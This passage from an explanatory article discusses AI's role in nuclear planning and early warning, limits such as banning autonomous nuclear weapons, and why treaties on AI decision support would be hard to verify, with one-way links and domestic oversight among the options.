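People who favour more AI support worry that broad limits would block tools that make nuclear war less likely or less destructive. McGuire expects large benefits in early warning. Vaddi thinks AI could also reduce the number of nuclear weapons planners need, and gives the example of a mobile launcher hidden in a forest. Planners with old information about its position might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of hitting it, but with better tracking, a conventional drone might be enough.

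Those savings are a good reason to use AI in planning and intelligence, but a weaker reason to let it recommend a strike at minute ten, when the president first has to know whether the attack is real. A plan that needs fewer weapons may also be easier to approve, much as a smaller strike on Iran drew more support in the survey by Slovic and colleagues.

Lin adds a use of AI that would strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously vets people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations, and AI could search the incoming records and flag concerns for a person to review. It could also help confirm the identity of someone trying to enter a restricted site. Both uses meet most of Lin's six conditions for lower risk.

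Even supporters want some limits. McGuire, for example, would prohibit fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future because their military advantage might be small. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the four steps from information synthesis to recommendation, which most of the official texts barely cover.

### Checking whether others comply

A treaty on these steps would be extremely hard to verify. Governments can use satellites to count missile silos and monitor submarine construction, but not to see what a computer is doing. Lin argues that on-site inspections would not help much either, because inspectors would have to examine the code running on a machine, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes in a paper for the Federation's meeting that nuclear inspectors can look for a significant quantity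 of enriched uranium or plutonium, but that it is much harder to say what quantity of computing power would be dangerous.

Physical barriers might be easier to inspect than code. Proposals described by Pravda.Ru include isolating launch systems from networks that run AI, and passing intelligence to command centres only through one-way links with human operators. An inspector could examine such a link but could not rule out a second connection, or an adviser telephoning the president with a machine's recommendation. These barriers would be much better for enforcing a ban on automatic launch than a ban on AI advice.

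Verification matters more when a government gives up more by complying. Lin is pessimistic mainly about agreements not to use AI to find and destroy an enemy's forces, where a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage. Requiring a person to check missile warnings protects a country from starting a war by mistake, so it has a reason to comply even if its rivals don't. That reason is weaker for a government that fears its leaders will be killed before they can retaliate.

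Congress could also require reports on which tools contribute to a president's briefing, and inspectors with security clearances could watch exercises and examine records. The Federation of American Scientists recommends this kind of domestic oversight, together with modest international steps such as agreeing on terms and sharing testing methods. Shared definitions would be a useful start, because two governments that promise to keep a human in the loop may mean quite different things by it.
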